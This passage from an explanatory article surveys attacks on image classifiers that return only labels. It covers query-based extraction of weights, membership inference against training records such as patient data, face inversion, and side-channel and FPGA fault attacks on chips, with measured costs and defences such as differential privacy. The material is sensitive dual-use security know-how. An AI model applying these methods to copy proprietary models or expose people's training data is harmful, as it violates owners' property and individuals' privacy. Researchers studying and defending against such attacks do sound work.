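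*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a much faster check. For the camera, the directions perpendicular to the boundary at each bend are (1, 2) on one side and (3, 1) on the other. The part of (3, 1) that points along (1, 2) is (1, 2) itself. Subtracting it leaves (2, −1), which matches the third neuron's weights. The attacker calculates this direction for each bend and groups the bends whose directions are nearly the same or opposite. Since the attacker doesn't know on which side the neuron is active, they do the subtraction both ways and use the better match.

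The result is exact here only because the neuron's weights happen to be perpendicular to (1, 2). In hundreds of dimensions, two unrelated directions are usually almost perpendicular, so the estimate is close. The estimate is less reliable for narrow layers, where Chen, Tang and colleagues used a somewhat slower check on four directions at a time.

Sorting 2,000 bends from the CIFAR-10 network took about 68 seconds, compared with an estimated 847 hours for the older method. For 100,000 bends in the first layer, the estimate for the older method is about 94 years, but Carlini and colleagues had expected to need only weeks for a million bends. Differences in hardware and programming probably explain some of this gap, so the speed-up may be smaller against a well-optimised version of the older method.

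The faster check let Chen, Tang and colleagues run more of the attack using only labels. On a digit classifier with four hidden layers of 64 neurons, they recovered the first two layers and 26 neurons of the third, but not their signs. The second layer alone took 1.8 billion queries and just over four hours.

They also attacked LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the whole picture, so bends caused by neurons in different places can help recover the same kernel. The attack recovered the 2,550 weights in LeNet-5's two convolutional layers with about 2.1 billion queries in under 13 hours. It works with max pooling, whereas earlier label-only attacks on convolutional networks worked only when the pooling layers averaged nearby values.

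### Complete copies of trained networks

After their 2024 paper, Carlini and colleagues ran a complete attack using only labels. The target was an artificial, untrained network with 32 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons. Ito and colleagues point out that the weight vectors in each hidden layer were at right angles to each other, and that Carlini and colleagues had set the biases so that each neuron was on about half the time. Both choices make it much easier to find the signs.

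In September 2026, Ito and colleagues made complete copies of ordinary trained networks. Their main advance is a way to find a neuron's sign without extra queries, using bends the attacker has already collected. This works because the boundary's slope depends on the neuron's weights only where the neuron is on. In the camera, the third neuron's weights, (2, −1), are perpendicular to (1, 2) but only 45 degrees from (3, 1), which suggests that the neuron is on to the right of the bend.

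In larger networks, a single bend can give the wrong answer, so the method compares how widely the alignment varies on each side over many bends. The neuron is probably on for the side where the alignment varies more. Training often gives neurons similar weights, which hides this difference between the sides, so the method first rescales the directions to reduce the overlap.

They tested this on a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, using 50 bends per neuron. The method got 506 of 510 signs right in the second to fifth layers, and a further check on which neurons contribute to the boundary's slope corrected the other four. Given the same bends, the walking method got 337 right, though its inventors recommend about 1,000 bends per neuron for most layers. In this noise-free test, the attacker had exact bends, exact weights up to sign, and a perfect copy of the earlier layers.

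In a complete attack, small errors in one layer carry over into the next, and the sorting step produces false groups. Bends from a later layer can seem to belong to a neuron in the current one. To test a suspected neuron, the attacker predicts another place where it should bend the boundary and queries the model there. If some of a neuron's weights are still missing, the attacker searches for more bends that could reveal them or uses cross-layer extraction.

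Ito and colleagues ran the whole attack on four networks with 16 neurons in each hidden layer. They then compared each copy's labels with the original's on 100,000 random inputs.

| Target network | Bends collected | Queries | Same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 4 hidden layers | 20,000 | 5.3 billion | 98.477% |
| Digits, 6 hidden layers | 400,000 | 106 billion | 99.948% |
| Clothing, 4 hidden layers | 20,000 | 5.3 billion | 100.000% |
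| Clothing, 6 hidden layers | 400,000 | 106 billion | 99.744% |

Nearly all the queries were used to collect bends, at about 265,000 queries per bend. The smaller networks have 13,546 parameters. If each parameter takes up 32 bits, the counting bound gives a minimum of about 130,000 queries, and the attack used roughly 40,000 times that many. Calculating the weights and signs was quick by comparison, taking a few minutes for the smaller networks and about an hour or more for the larger ones.

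The recovered weights were very close to the originals. The largest error was less than 0.00001 after the researchers scaled each hidden neuron's weights to a total length of 1. The attack left out neurons that were on for at most 1% of random inputs: three in the larger digit network and one in the larger clothing network. The smaller digit network had none, so its 1.5% disagreement must have another cause, probably numerical errors.

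The 100,000 test inputs were random noise, not pictures of digits or clothes. A neuron that is almost always off for noise may be on more often for real pictures, so copies without that neuron might do worse in normal use. This doesn't affect the two smaller networks, whose copies have every neuron.

### Would this work on a deployed chip?

All these attacks on parameters rely on assumptions about the target that strongly favor the attacker. Since 2024, researchers have relaxed some of these assumptions, but not the ones that matter most for chips.

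| Assumption | Relaxed in label-only attacks? | Typical deployed chip |
|---|---|---|
| The model has only two classes | Yes, by Carlini and colleagues | Often has more |
| Every layer is fully connected, so each neuron uses all the previous layer's outputs | Partly, for convolutional layers with pooling | Image classifiers usually have convolutional layers |
| The attacker knows the architecture | No | The maker may keep it secret |
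| Inputs can be any real numbers | No | Pixels are usually whole numbers from 0 to 255 |
| The network calculates with high precision | No | Often uses small fixed-size numbers |

An attacker might learn the architecture from a product's documentation, from a known design the maker reused, or from the kind of test Oh and colleagues developed. Measuring the chip's physical behaviour can also help, as the section on holding the chip explains.

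Whole-number pixels are a more serious obstacle. Chen, Dong and colleagues tested their attack at different levels of precision on a network with 2,048 inputs and four hidden neurons. When they located boundary points to within 10^−12, the largest error in the weights was about 0.0007. At 10^−14, it was less than 0.000005. An 8-bit pixel can change only in steps of 1/255, which is about four billion times as large as 10^−12. Measuring between distant boundary points, the method used for the whole-number camera, helps less in a ReLU network because the boundary may bend again before the points are far enough apart.

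Low-precision arithmetic causes a similar problem inside the chip. If a circuit rounds its results after each layer, its outputs change in small jumps, and the decision boundary is no longer made of perfectly flat pieces. An attacker looking closely enough to find a bend would also find steps caused by rounding. But low precision could help a different kind of attack. A two-bit weight has only four possible values, so a rough estimate might be enough to identify it exactly.

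Query speed may be less of a problem for someone who owns the chip. If the digit chip described earlier accepted precise enough inputs, it could answer 5.3 billion queries in under 13 hours and 106 billion in about ten days. At $1 per thousand images, a cloud service would charge about $5.3 million for the smaller attack and $106 million for the larger.

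## What do labels reveal about the training data?

An attacker can use labels to copy a classifier, and also to learn something about whose records it was trained on. Membership inference is the attempt to determine whether a particular record was in the training set, which can itself be sensitive information. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that predicts how cancer patients will react to a drug. Anyone who has a person's measurements and finds that those measurements were in the training set learns that the person has cancer.

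### From confidence to distance

Neural networks often overfit, meaning they learn their training examples too closely and do worse on new ones. They also tend to be more confident about training examples. The first membership attacks used this to guess that a record was in the training set if the model's confidence was high enough. Returning only the label therefore looked like a good defence.

With a single label, an attacker can use the gap attack, which guesses that a record is a member of the training set if the model labels it correctly. When half the records tested are members, the attack's accuracy is

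1/2 + (accuracy on training data − accuracy on new data)/2

If a model labels all its training photographs correctly and 80% of new ones, the gap attack is right 60% of the time.

More queries help because distance to the decision boundary can replace confidence. In the two-pixel camera, the picture (0.3, 0.3) has a dark logit 0.3 above its bright logit, so its probability of being dark is 57.4%. Its distance from the boundary is 0.3 divided by √5, the length of the weight vector (1, 2), which is 0.134. The divisor is the same for every picture, so ranking dark pictures by distance gives the same order as ranking them by confidence. Distance tracks confidence less closely in a neural network, but training examples still tend to lie farther from the boundary than other examples, and an attacker can measure the distance with HopSkipJump.

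Suppose an attacker tests six photographs on the wolf, husky and cat classifier and guesses "member" for any photograph with a distance above 1.0. A photograph that the model mislabels is given a distance of 0.

| Photograph | In the training set? | Distance | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 1.9 | Member |
| B | Yes | 1.4 | Member |
| C | Yes | 0.8 | Non-member (wrong) |
| D | No | 2.3 | Member (wrong) |
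| E | No | 0.6 | Non-member |
| F | No | 0 | Non-member |

Four of the six guesses are right. Photograph D might be an unusually clear picture of a wolf, which the model can classify easily even though the photograph was not in its training data.

### The first label-only attacks

Choquette-Choo and colleagues developed this attack at about the same time as Li and Zhang, who described it in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020). Both papers appeared at conferences in 2021. On one heavily overfitted CIFAR-10 classifier, Li and Zhang measured an average distance of 1.08 for training pictures and 0.11 for others.

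On a CIFAR-100 classifier, the distance attack was right 88.0% of the time, compared with 88.1% for an attack that used all the probabilities. But the gap attack alone reached 83.5%. By the formula above, this model was 67 percentage points more accurate on its training pictures than on new ones, so a single label was enough to identify most members. On a handwritten-digit classifier with a gap of about 6 points, the distance attack was right only 57.8% of the time.

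Choquette-Choo and colleagues needed about 2,500 queries per picture to match the attack that used probabilities. They also tried a simpler method, which adds random noise to a picture many times and counts how often the label stays the same. With fewer than 300 queries, the simpler method did better than measuring the distance. It also works on tables of yes-or-no entries, where the attacker flips a few entries at random. On a model trained on shopping records, it was right 87.4% of the time with 10,000 queries per record, compared with 86.1% for the attack that used probabilities.

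The attacker also has to choose a threshold. Choquette-Choo and colleagues set theirs using a shadow model, which the attacker trains on similar data and so knows which examples it was trained on. Li and Zhang needed no such data. They made 100 images of random pixels, which were certainly not in the training set, and measured their distances from the boundary. Thresholds across a wide range in the middle of those distances worked about equally well.

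These attacks also defeated MemGuard, a defence that adds misleading noise to the probabilities without changing the label. On the shopping model, MemGuard reduced the accuracy of the probability-based attack to 50%, no better than guessing, but had no effect on the label-based attack.

### Why average accuracy misleads

These accuracies come from tests in which half the records were members of the training set. Real searches are rarely so balanced. Suppose a hospital trained a model on the records of 1,000 of its 100,000 patients, and an attack is right 85% of the time for members and non-members alike. The attack correctly flags 850 members but also wrongly flags 14,850 of the other 99,000 patients, so only about 5% of the people it flags were in the training set.

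Researchers therefore now prefer to report the true-positive rate (the share of members that the attack finds) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members that it wrongly flags as members). *LeakBoost* (2026) treats the older average measure, AUC, as supplementary. AUC is the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, so random guessing gives 0.5. It also counts results at thresholds where the attack wrongly flags too many people to be useful.

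Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2023) found in *Chameleon* that the first label-only attacks do badly by the stricter measure. They strengthened the attack by planting altered records in the training data beforehand, which most attackers can't do. Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. In the example above, a threshold of 2.0 leaves only photograph D, which is wrongly named as a member. Peng, Maji and colleagues (2024) saw the same effect on CIFAR-10 in *OSLO*. When they set the threshold so high that a HopSkipJump attack named only 4.4% of the pictures as members, 39% of those pictures were still non-members.

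### Comparing a record with itself

The newer attacks test whether a record is farther from the boundary than it would be if the model had not been trained on it. Suppose that in models trained without them, photographs A to E typically lie 1.1, 0.7, 0.3, 2.4 and 0.6 from the boundary. In the target model, A, B and C are at least 0.5 farther away, while D and E are at nearly the same distance as before. A threshold of 0.3 on the difference correctly identifies which of the five photographs were in the training data.

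OSLO tests whether a picture was in the training set with one query to the target model. The attacker trains several models on similar data and uses them to alter the picture just enough to fool models that have never seen it. If the target still labels the altered picture correctly, the attacker guesses that the original was in the training set. On a CIFAR-100 classifier, OSLO found 18.9% of training-set members at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with at most 2.7% for earlier label-only attacks. At a rate of 0.1%, it found 6.7%, compared with 0.3%. Peng and colleagues tested only 1,000 non-members, so the 0.1% rate allows just one false positive, and a different sample could easily have changed that comparison.

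In the hospital example, an attack that matched OSLO's true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate would flag 189 members and 990 other patients. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, it would flag 67 members and 99 others, so most of the flagged patients would still not be members.

In *You Only Query Once*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) describe another one-query attack, YOQO. It alters a record until models trained with the original give the altered version the correct label and models trained without the original give it a wrong one. The attacker then submits the altered record to the target model and guesses that the original was in the training data if the label is correct. Because the result is only a yes or no, the attacker has no threshold to raise when avoiding false positives is important.

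*Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes DHAttack, which moves a picture towards a plain white image in 30 equal steps and measures how far it gets before the label changes. The attacker repeats this on 256 shadow models trained without the picture. If the distance is unusually large for the target model compared with the shadow models, that suggests the target was trained on the picture. The attacker doesn't need to find the shortest distance to a label change, because every model is tested along the same path. Each step changes a pixel by at most 8.5 brightness levels, so the attack should also work on a chip that accepts only whole-number pixel values.

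Li, Li and colleagues compared several attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier. TrajectoryMIA, from 2022, combines the boundary distance with a record of how a copy of the model learned.

| Attack | Queries per picture | Members found at 0.1% false positives | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 300 | 0.17% | 0.700 |
| Boundary distance | 6,500 | 0.19% | 0.725 |
| TrajectoryMIA | 1,000 | 0.34% | 0.730 |
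| YOQO | 1 | 0.18% | 0.718 |
| DHAttack | 30 | 1.56% | 0.719 |

DHAttack has a slightly lower AUC than plain boundary distance, but it finds eight times as many members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, where random guessing would find 0.1% of them. Its query count excludes the 20,000 pictures that the attacker first has the target label for training the shadow models. By default, the attacker also knows the target's architecture.

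The classifier in the table was 24 points more accurate on its training pictures than on new ones. On two traffic-sign classifiers with gaps of 8 and 7 points, DHAttack found 0.68% and 0.16% of members at the same false-positive rate. The second figure is barely better than guessing, so these attacks may reveal very little about the training data of a model that generalises well.

Someone with many records to test can copy the model first and measure all the distances on the copy. *LoMime* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) did this with small networks trained on tables. For a model trained on the places people had visited, 100,000 queries produced a copy that leaked as much as the original (AUC 0.90, compared with 0.89). Copies of models trained on shopping and hospital records took a million queries and leaked slightly less than the originals. If a direct distance attack takes 10,000 queries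 per record, a million queries would test only 100 records. OSLO could test a million records with that many queries, but it needs a large set of similar data, while *LoMime* started with about a tenth as many records as the target's training set.

Researchers have also extended label-only membership inference to other kinds of model. *Graph-Level Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2025) covers classifiers of graphs, which are sets of linked items. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether a language model was trained on a given text, and *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) does the same for everything about one entity. For language models, "label-only" means the attacker sees the generated text without its probabilities, which still gives far more information than a class name.

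### What protection costs

Hiding or disguising the scores doesn't stop these attacks, so the owner has to change how the model learns. Two common methods reduce overfitting: L2 regularisation penalises large weights, and dropout switches off random neurons during training. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result. The usual method, DP-SGD, caps each record's influence on every training step and adds random noise. Its guarantee limits every membership attack, whatever the attacker sees:

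true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

The owner chooses ε, and δ is very small. With ε = 1, an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can find at most about 0.27% of members. With ε = 20, the multiplier is 485 million and the formula guarantees practically nothing, although the noise may still help.

Oksuz and colleagues measured both sides of the trade-off on the model trained on places people had visited. The attack accuracies are for direct attacks on each model.

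| Defence | Accuracy on new data | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 88.7% |
| Dropout, strongest setting | 61.3% | 84.7% |
| L2 regularisation, strongest setting | 66.6% | 81.7% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 100 | 61.2% | 84.3% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 20 | 60.0% | 73.7% |

At ε = 20, DP-SGD lowered the model's accuracy by less than one point, though Oksuz and colleagues describe the loss as notable. The defended model disagreed with the undefended one on about a third of labels, which would matter to an owner replacing a product already in use. L2 regularisation made the model more accurate because the researchers had deliberately overfitted it. A careful owner would probably have used some regularisation already, and so would have less to gain.

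Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that protection reduced accuracy more on CIFAR-10 classifiers trained on 2,500 pictures. Only DP-SGD and strong L2 regularisation consistently reduced the leak, and both lowered accuracy a lot. Keeping accuracy close to the undefended model's required an ε above 100. The best compromise was to start from a model trained on other, non-private pictures and then apply DP-SGD.

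Reducing overfitting can even make training data easier to identify. When the researchers also trained a model on slightly shifted copies of each picture, its accuracy on new pictures rose from 49.7% to 58.7%. But the model had also learned the shifted copies, and this helped an attack that checks whether the label stays the same when a picture is shifted slightly.

### Recovering a typical face

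In model inversion, the attacker starts with a label and tries to produce an input typical of that class. The usual target is a face recognition model with one class per person. The attacker needs a generator, which is a network that turns a list of random numbers into a realistic face. They can train it on public photographs.

BREP-MI, from 2022, was an early attack of this kind to use only labels. It works in three steps:

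1. Generate random faces until the model labels one as the chosen person.
2. Change that face's list of numbers by the same amount in many random directions, and query each resulting face.
3. Move away from the changes that lost the label. If none did, try larger changes.

HopSkipJump uses similar signs to find small changes that cross the boundary, whereas BREP-MI uses them to move deeper into the class. *Trap-MID* (2024) reports that BREP-MI took 553 rounds to find starting faces for all 1,000 people on an unprotected model. Finding them can be much harder when the model is trained to recognize many more people, and *From Head to Tail* (2025) says that existing label-only attacks need millions of queries. It suggests targeting only the people whose labels appear most often in a first batch of generated faces. *MIBench* (2024) explains that LOKT, a successor to BREP-MI, uses the labels to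 train surrogate models and then attacks those with full access.

A recovered face shows what the model associates with a label. If each class is one person, the face may resemble that person closely enough to be a serious breach of privacy. But the generator makes every result look like a real face and adds details it learned from the public photographs, so realism is not evidence of a good likeness. Researchers often check the likeness with a second face classifier, which can also be wrong. Someone who doesn't already know what the person looks like would need other evidence before relying on the picture.

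The reconstructed face also doesn't prove that a particular photograph was in the training set. *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024), a survey, notes that these attacks usually recover representative examples, attributes or part of the training data. If a class covers many people, such as "smiling", the face may not match any real person. A representative example can still be revealing, and *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* (2025) points out that inverting a medical classifier might produce an image showing a rare condition.

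Trap-MID protects a model by training it to respond to hidden patterns, so that an attacker's search finds those patterns instead of a person's likeness. Against a protected model, BREP-MI had found starting faces for only 942 of the 1,000 people after 820,000 rounds. In a separate test on 300 people, none of the faces it recovered counted as a match. Another defence, negative label smoothing, changes the target probabilities used in training. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) lists it among the methods that reduce inversion.

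### Finding out what kind of data the owner used

Membership inference and inversion assume that the attacker knows roughly what the model classifies. An investigator who seizes a device with an unlabelled chip may not know whether it recognises faces or traffic signs. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2023) address this problem in *Finding Meaningful Distributions of ML Black-boxes under Forensic Investigation*. Their method needs only the winning class for each input, and that class can be a number with no name.

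The investigator submits pictures from all 1,000 ImageNet categories, along with noisy, shifted and rotated versions, and looks at which categories go to each of the model's classes. For class i, the search favours sets of pictures with a high value of

α × (share of the pictures labelled i) + (1 − α) × (average closeness of their categories)

The weight α is between 0 and 1. ImageNet arranges its categories in a tree, and the closeness of two categories is 1 divided by the number of steps between them.

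A CIFAR-10 classifier gave the label "airplane" to 94% of airliners, 92% of wings, 84% of warplanes and 74% of hammerhead sharks. The shark is far from the others in the tree, so the search drops it and keeps the three categories related to aircraft. At fifty pictures per category, the search takes 50,000 queries, not counting the altered versions. The colour-photograph chip described earlier could label that many pictures in under half a minute.

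Zhang and colleagues trained copies of the classifier on 5,000 pictures each. A copy trained on pictures selected by their search was 72.0% accurate, compared with 35.5% for one trained on random ImageNet pictures and 81.3% for one trained on unused pictures from CIFAR-10, the original dataset. The search therefore gave much of the benefit of having the original data, without finding the training set.

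The researchers also tried two undocumented models from Hugging Face. One had 1,000 classes, 991 of which each matched a single ImageNet category. Its accuracy was 99.5% on ImageNet's training pictures and 69.5% on the test pictures, which is strong evidence that it was trained on ImageNet. With that gap, even the one-query gap attack would be right 65% of the time in a test where half the pictures were training pictures. The other model had three classes, all matching "plant". A separate collection of leaf pictures narrowed this down to leaves like those of the bean family. The model's file name contained the word "beans", so the guess was probably right, but the researchers could have seen the name beforehand.

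The search can only find subjects that its picture collection covers, and a classifier's owner can make its results misleading. Zhang and colleagues added 500 CIFAR-10 pictures to each class in a digit classifier's training data, putting aeroplanes in the class for zero. The classifier still read 99.2% of digits correctly, but the search indicated that the class for zero contained aircraft.

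## What more can an attacker learn by holding the chip?

A chip that outputs only "wolf" still has to compute scores for wolf, husky and cat to pick the largest. Those scores affect how much power the chip draws and the electromagnetic signal it gives off, and someone who holds the chip can measure both. Both are side channels, meaning they leak information through a computation's physical behaviour instead of through its answer.

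Chips store numbers as ones and zeros, and changing a bit takes a small burst of current. An 8-bit chip stores 7 as 00000111 and 8 as 00001000. If a set of wires carries only zeros, putting a 7 on them changes three bits and putting an 8 on them changes only one. An attacker can hold a small probe close to the chip and record the signal from these bursts with an oscilloscope. A recording of one computation is called a trace.

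The number of changed bits doesn't identify a value, since replacing 0 with 7, 11 or 13 changes three bits in each case. Attackers therefore combine many traces, or first study a second device whose values they know.

### Reading ten logits from a microcontroller

Coqueret and Sentieys (2023), in *When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence*, recovered all ten logits of a handwritten-digit classifier from its electromagnetic signal. The classifier ran on an STM32 microcontroller, a small general-purpose processor, and used 8-bit numbers throughout. Its software came from NNOM, an open-source framework for running neural networks on microcontrollers. The attack has four stages:

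1. **Profile an identical device.** The attacker gets the same microcontroller, loads the same software and records traces for inputs whose logits they know. A trained classifier usually gives one high logit and many low ones, so the researchers changed the software on this device to make every value equally common. They recorded 1.9 million traces and trained a second neural network to recognise a logit's value from a trace.
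2. **Measure the target.** The attacker submits a picture to the target several times and records a trace each time.
3. **Recover the logits.** For each trace, the second network gives a probability for every possible value of a logit. The attacker combines these probabilities across the traces and picks the likeliest value.
4. **Run an attack that needs scores.** The researchers used ZOO, which makes a pixel slightly brighter and slightly darker, compares the resulting scores and so estimates which way to change it.

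Using the second neural network, the attack recovered all ten logits within 5 traces. With simpler statistical models in its place, the attack recovered 66% of logits after 11 traces or 80% after 10. The ten logits together can carry up to 80 bits, compared with at most 3.3 for the label.

The researchers compared this attack with one that needs no probe. They used 6,000 labels from the target to train a surrogate with the same architecture, then tried the surrogate's adversarial examples on the target.

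| | Logits from the side channel | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Examples that fooled the target | 100% | 56.6% |
| Average straight-line distance | 7.54 | 5.80 |
| Requests | 1.9 million | 6,000 |

The 100% apparently counts only the examples that ZOO completed, and those fool the target by definition because ZOO works on the target itself. Coqueret and Sentieys note that ZOO sometimes failed to produce an example within 10,000 rounds.

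The 1.9 million requests are also less of an obstacle because the attacker sends them to their own device. The attacker can then reuse the profile against other models that run the same software on the same hardware. The researchers calculate that an attack of 10,000 rounds takes at most 50,000 traces from the target.

The changes to the pictures were large. In a 28 × 28 picture, a distance of 7.54 means each pixel typically changes by about 69 brightness levels out of 255, which anyone would notice. Coqueret and Sentieys think the changes were this large because the inputs were 8-bit. They left a comparison with decision-based attacks for later, so HopSkipJump might have done as well without any measurements.

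The set-up also helped the attacker. The researchers had an open copy of the device, on which they could change the software and see every logit. They added a trigger signal to mark the start of softmax on the oscilloscope, although they say the pattern of softmax is easy to recognise without one. They also compiled the software without optimisation, and unoptimised code usually loads the same values from memory more often.

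### Would leaving out softmax help?

NNOM's softmax function first finds the largest logit by loading each logit from memory and comparing it with the largest so far. Coqueret and Sentieys traced the leak to these loads, which happen before softmax computes any probabilities.

A device that returns only a label still has to find the largest logit, so leaving out softmax probably wouldn't remove the leak. This is an inference, because the researchers tested only a classifier with softmax, though they expect any unprotected handling of logits to leak. The same concern applies when an FPGA leaves the choice of label to an ordinary processor.

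Dropping a common multiplier or offset, as FINN can, wouldn't protect the logits much either. The attacker would recover rescaled or shifted logits and could still tell whether a change to the picture brings the husky score closer to the wolf score. A circuit that compares many logits at once might be harder to read because their signals overlap.

### Watching a neuron switch

The label-only methods for recovering weights use most of their queries to look for bends in the decision boundary. With a probe, an attacker can detect a neuron switching on or off even where the label doesn't change.

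In the three-label camera, the third neuron switches where 2x − y − 0.4 = 0. An attacker who can tell when the neuron's state changes can find the switch by bisection, at (0.2, 0) along the bottom edge of the map and at (0.7, 1) along the top edge. The line through these two points gives the neuron's weights and bias up to a common factor. An attacker who saw only labels could not find either point, because all the pictures near the first are labelled dark and all those near the second are labelled glare.

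Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024), in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, used this idea on the same type of microcontroller. The chip's software applied ReLU by building a mask of 32 ones for a positive number or 32 zeros for a negative one, so the traces fell into two groups. An attacker could separate the groups with a standard clustering method without knowing which one meant "on", so the attack needs no second device for profiling.

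It also avoids two problems that slow down the label-only methods. The microcontroller processes neurons one after another, so the attacker knows which neuron each signal belongs to and doesn't have to sort bends. The attacker can also compare the states of different neurons, which leaves only two possible sets of signs for a whole layer. Only the correct set fits the measurements from the next layer.

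| Target | Parameters | Queries | Same label as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| The CIFAR-10 design that Carlini and colleagues attacked | 935,370 | 77 million | 97.2% |
| A larger fully connected network | 1,721,802 | 67 million | 93.2% |
| A shortened MobileNet, a convolutional design for small devices | 5,234 | 400,000 | 88.4% |

By comparison, the label-only attack by Ito and colleagues took 5.3 billion queries to copy a network with 13,546 parameters. But the query counts in the table apply only if a single trace always reveals the neuron's state correctly. When Coqueret and colleagues measured 12 neurons on the real device, a single trace was correct 85.9% of the time.

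Finding one switching point takes about 40 readings, and a single mistake can make the result wrong. When each reading is 85.9% accurate, all 40 are right only 0.2% of the time. A majority vote over 13 traces raises the accuracy of each reading to 99.9%, which makes 96.1% of the points correct. For the first network in the table, this would take about a billion traces, or 12 days at 1,000 traces a second. The researchers measured the leak on a real chip but recovered the weights with error-free readings.

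Most of the disagreement between the copies and the originals came from the last layer, which has no ReLU and so no switching points. The researchers trained that layer to match the target's labels. When they gave the MobileNet copy the original's last layer, it agreed with the original 99.56% of the time. Even with the trained last layers, 90% to 99% of the adversarial examples made on the copies fooled the originals, depending on the network and the method.

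The experiments used 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. The researchers left 8-bit networks and chips that process many neurons at once for later work.

### Guessing weights one at a time

An attacker can also try to infer each weight from the chip's power use, using a method called correlation power analysis. For each guess at the weight, the attacker predicts how many ones the binary result should contain for several inputs, then checks which guess best fits the measured power traces.

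Suppose a chip multiplies a pixel value by a secret weight of 3, and the attacker can measure the number of ones in the product:

| Pixel value | Ones measured | Predicted for weight 3 | For weight 5 | For weight 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 (binary 11) | 2 (101) | 2 (110) |
| 3 | 2 | 2 (1001) | 4 (1111) | 2 (10010) |
| 5 | 4 | 4 (1111) | 3 (11001) | 4 (11110) |

The measurements rule out 5 but not 6, because 6 is double 3 and doubling a binary number only adds a zero at the end. This ambiguity usually disappears when the chip adds the product to a running total. For example, if the total and the pixel value are both 1, a weight of 3 gives 4 (binary 100), which has a single one, while a weight of 6 gives 7 (binary 111), which has three.

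In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated this attack on complete trained networks, at first giving the attacker noise-free measurements. Under these conditions, breaking the AES cipher takes fewer than ten traces. Making a copy as accurate as the original took 5,000 traces for a network with 8 layers and 20,000 for one with 11. For ResNet-18, which has 21 layers by their count, 200,000 traces were not enough, and the computation had already cost more than $5,000.

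Rounding is one reason networks are harder to read than ciphers. The simulated networks used 16-bit floating-point numbers, which are about 0.008 apart between 8 and 16. Once the running total is that large, two slightly different weights often produce exactly the same total. The values in deeper layers also vary less from picture to picture, so the attacker has less to compare. Even with 150,000 perfect traces, the attack did not recover every weight of the 8-layer network exactly, although 5,000 had been enough to produce an equally accurate copy.

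Realistic noise made the attack much harder. The researchers chose a noise level that reproduced the results of an earlier experiment on an Nvidia chip for small devices. With 12.24 million traces, they recovered 33.9% of the weights in the first layer of a trained image classifier and 1.74% in the second.

These results make it unlikely that an attacker could read a whole modern network this way. They are less informative about the small networks in many label-only chips, which often use whole numbers. Qaiss and colleagues say such models may be easier to attack, but did not test them. Even a partial copy can help an attacker. In the team's noise-free simulations, attackers who kept the recovered early layers and trained the rest needed less data than those who started from scratch, and made adversarial examples that fooled the target more often.

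### Attacks on FPGAs and ASICs

All these weight attacks assume that the attacker knows the architecture. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) showed how to recover it from Google's Edge TPU, an ASIC for running neural networks in small devices. Google doesn't publish the chip's internal design.

The researchers removed the fan and heat sink, scanned the chip's surface in a 10 × 10 grid, and placed their probe where the signal was strongest. They then identified the network one layer at a time. For each layer, they ran candidate layers on the device, recorded their electromagnetic signals, and looked for the signal that best matched the target's. This keeps the search manageable because the attacker never has to try every combination of layers.

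TPUXtract recovered layer types, sizes, filter settings and activation functions with 99.91% accuracy. The tests included large published designs such as ResNet-50 and Inception V3. Earlier attacks that relied on a trained classifier could recognise only designs like those in their training data. TPUXtract doesn't need the chip's output, so returning only a label doesn't prevent the attack. However, the attacker must run their own models on the device, which a sealed product might prevent. NC State says its researchers disclosed the vulnerability to Google.

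TPUXtract doesn't recover weights. Kurian and colleagues list an earlier attack on AMD's neural network processor for FPGAs that recovered the weights of a convolutional network's first two layers. Other researchers had recovered weights from FPGA designs for binary networks, in which each weight has only two possible values.

The Edge TPU also leaks the images it classifies. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues reconstructed input images from the chip's electromagnetic signal, using a profile of the device and a network that generates images. The victim here is the person whose face or medical scan the chip processes, rather than the model's owner.

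### Sharing an FPGA with a stranger

An attacker may not need a probe if they can put their own circuit on the same chip. Cloud companies rent out FPGAs, and researchers have proposed letting several customers use different parts of one FPGA at the same time. These customers would share its power supply.

A ring oscillator is a loop of logic gates that keeps switching between 0 and 1. It slows down when the voltage drops, so a customer can count its switches to estimate how much power a neighbour is using. *Deep-Dup*, by Rakin, Luo and colleagues (2020), cites experiments that used such sensors to recover RSA and AES encryption keys. In other experiments, signals in one long wire revealed information about a neighbouring wire. These results don't show that a neighbour could read a classifier's logits, because logits change with every picture while an encryption key stays the same.

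An attacker can also cause errors by switching on many ring oscillators at once, which makes the voltage dip and delays signals elsewhere on the chip. In Deep-Dup, the attacker does this while the victim's circuit is loading weights from memory. The circuit then reads one package of weights twice, and the duplicate replaces the next package.

The attacker tries corrupting different sets of packages and keeps the sets that most harm the model's answers on sample pictures. The researchers tested this on a shared FPGA they had set up themselves. Corrupting 20 of ResNet-50's 23 million weight packages made it misclassify every ostrich photograph in the test. A single corrupted package was enough to ruin the accuracy of MobileNetV2, a smaller network.

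Unlike an adversarial example, this attack needs no change to the photograph. Rakin and colleagues measure the harm with the model's loss, which is usually calculated from probabilities. A label-only attacker would probably have to count wrong labels, which is a rougher measure. When Rakin and colleagues wrote the paper, cloud companies did not yet let customers use the same FPGA at once, so the attack was a warning about a possible future service.

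### Hiding the signal

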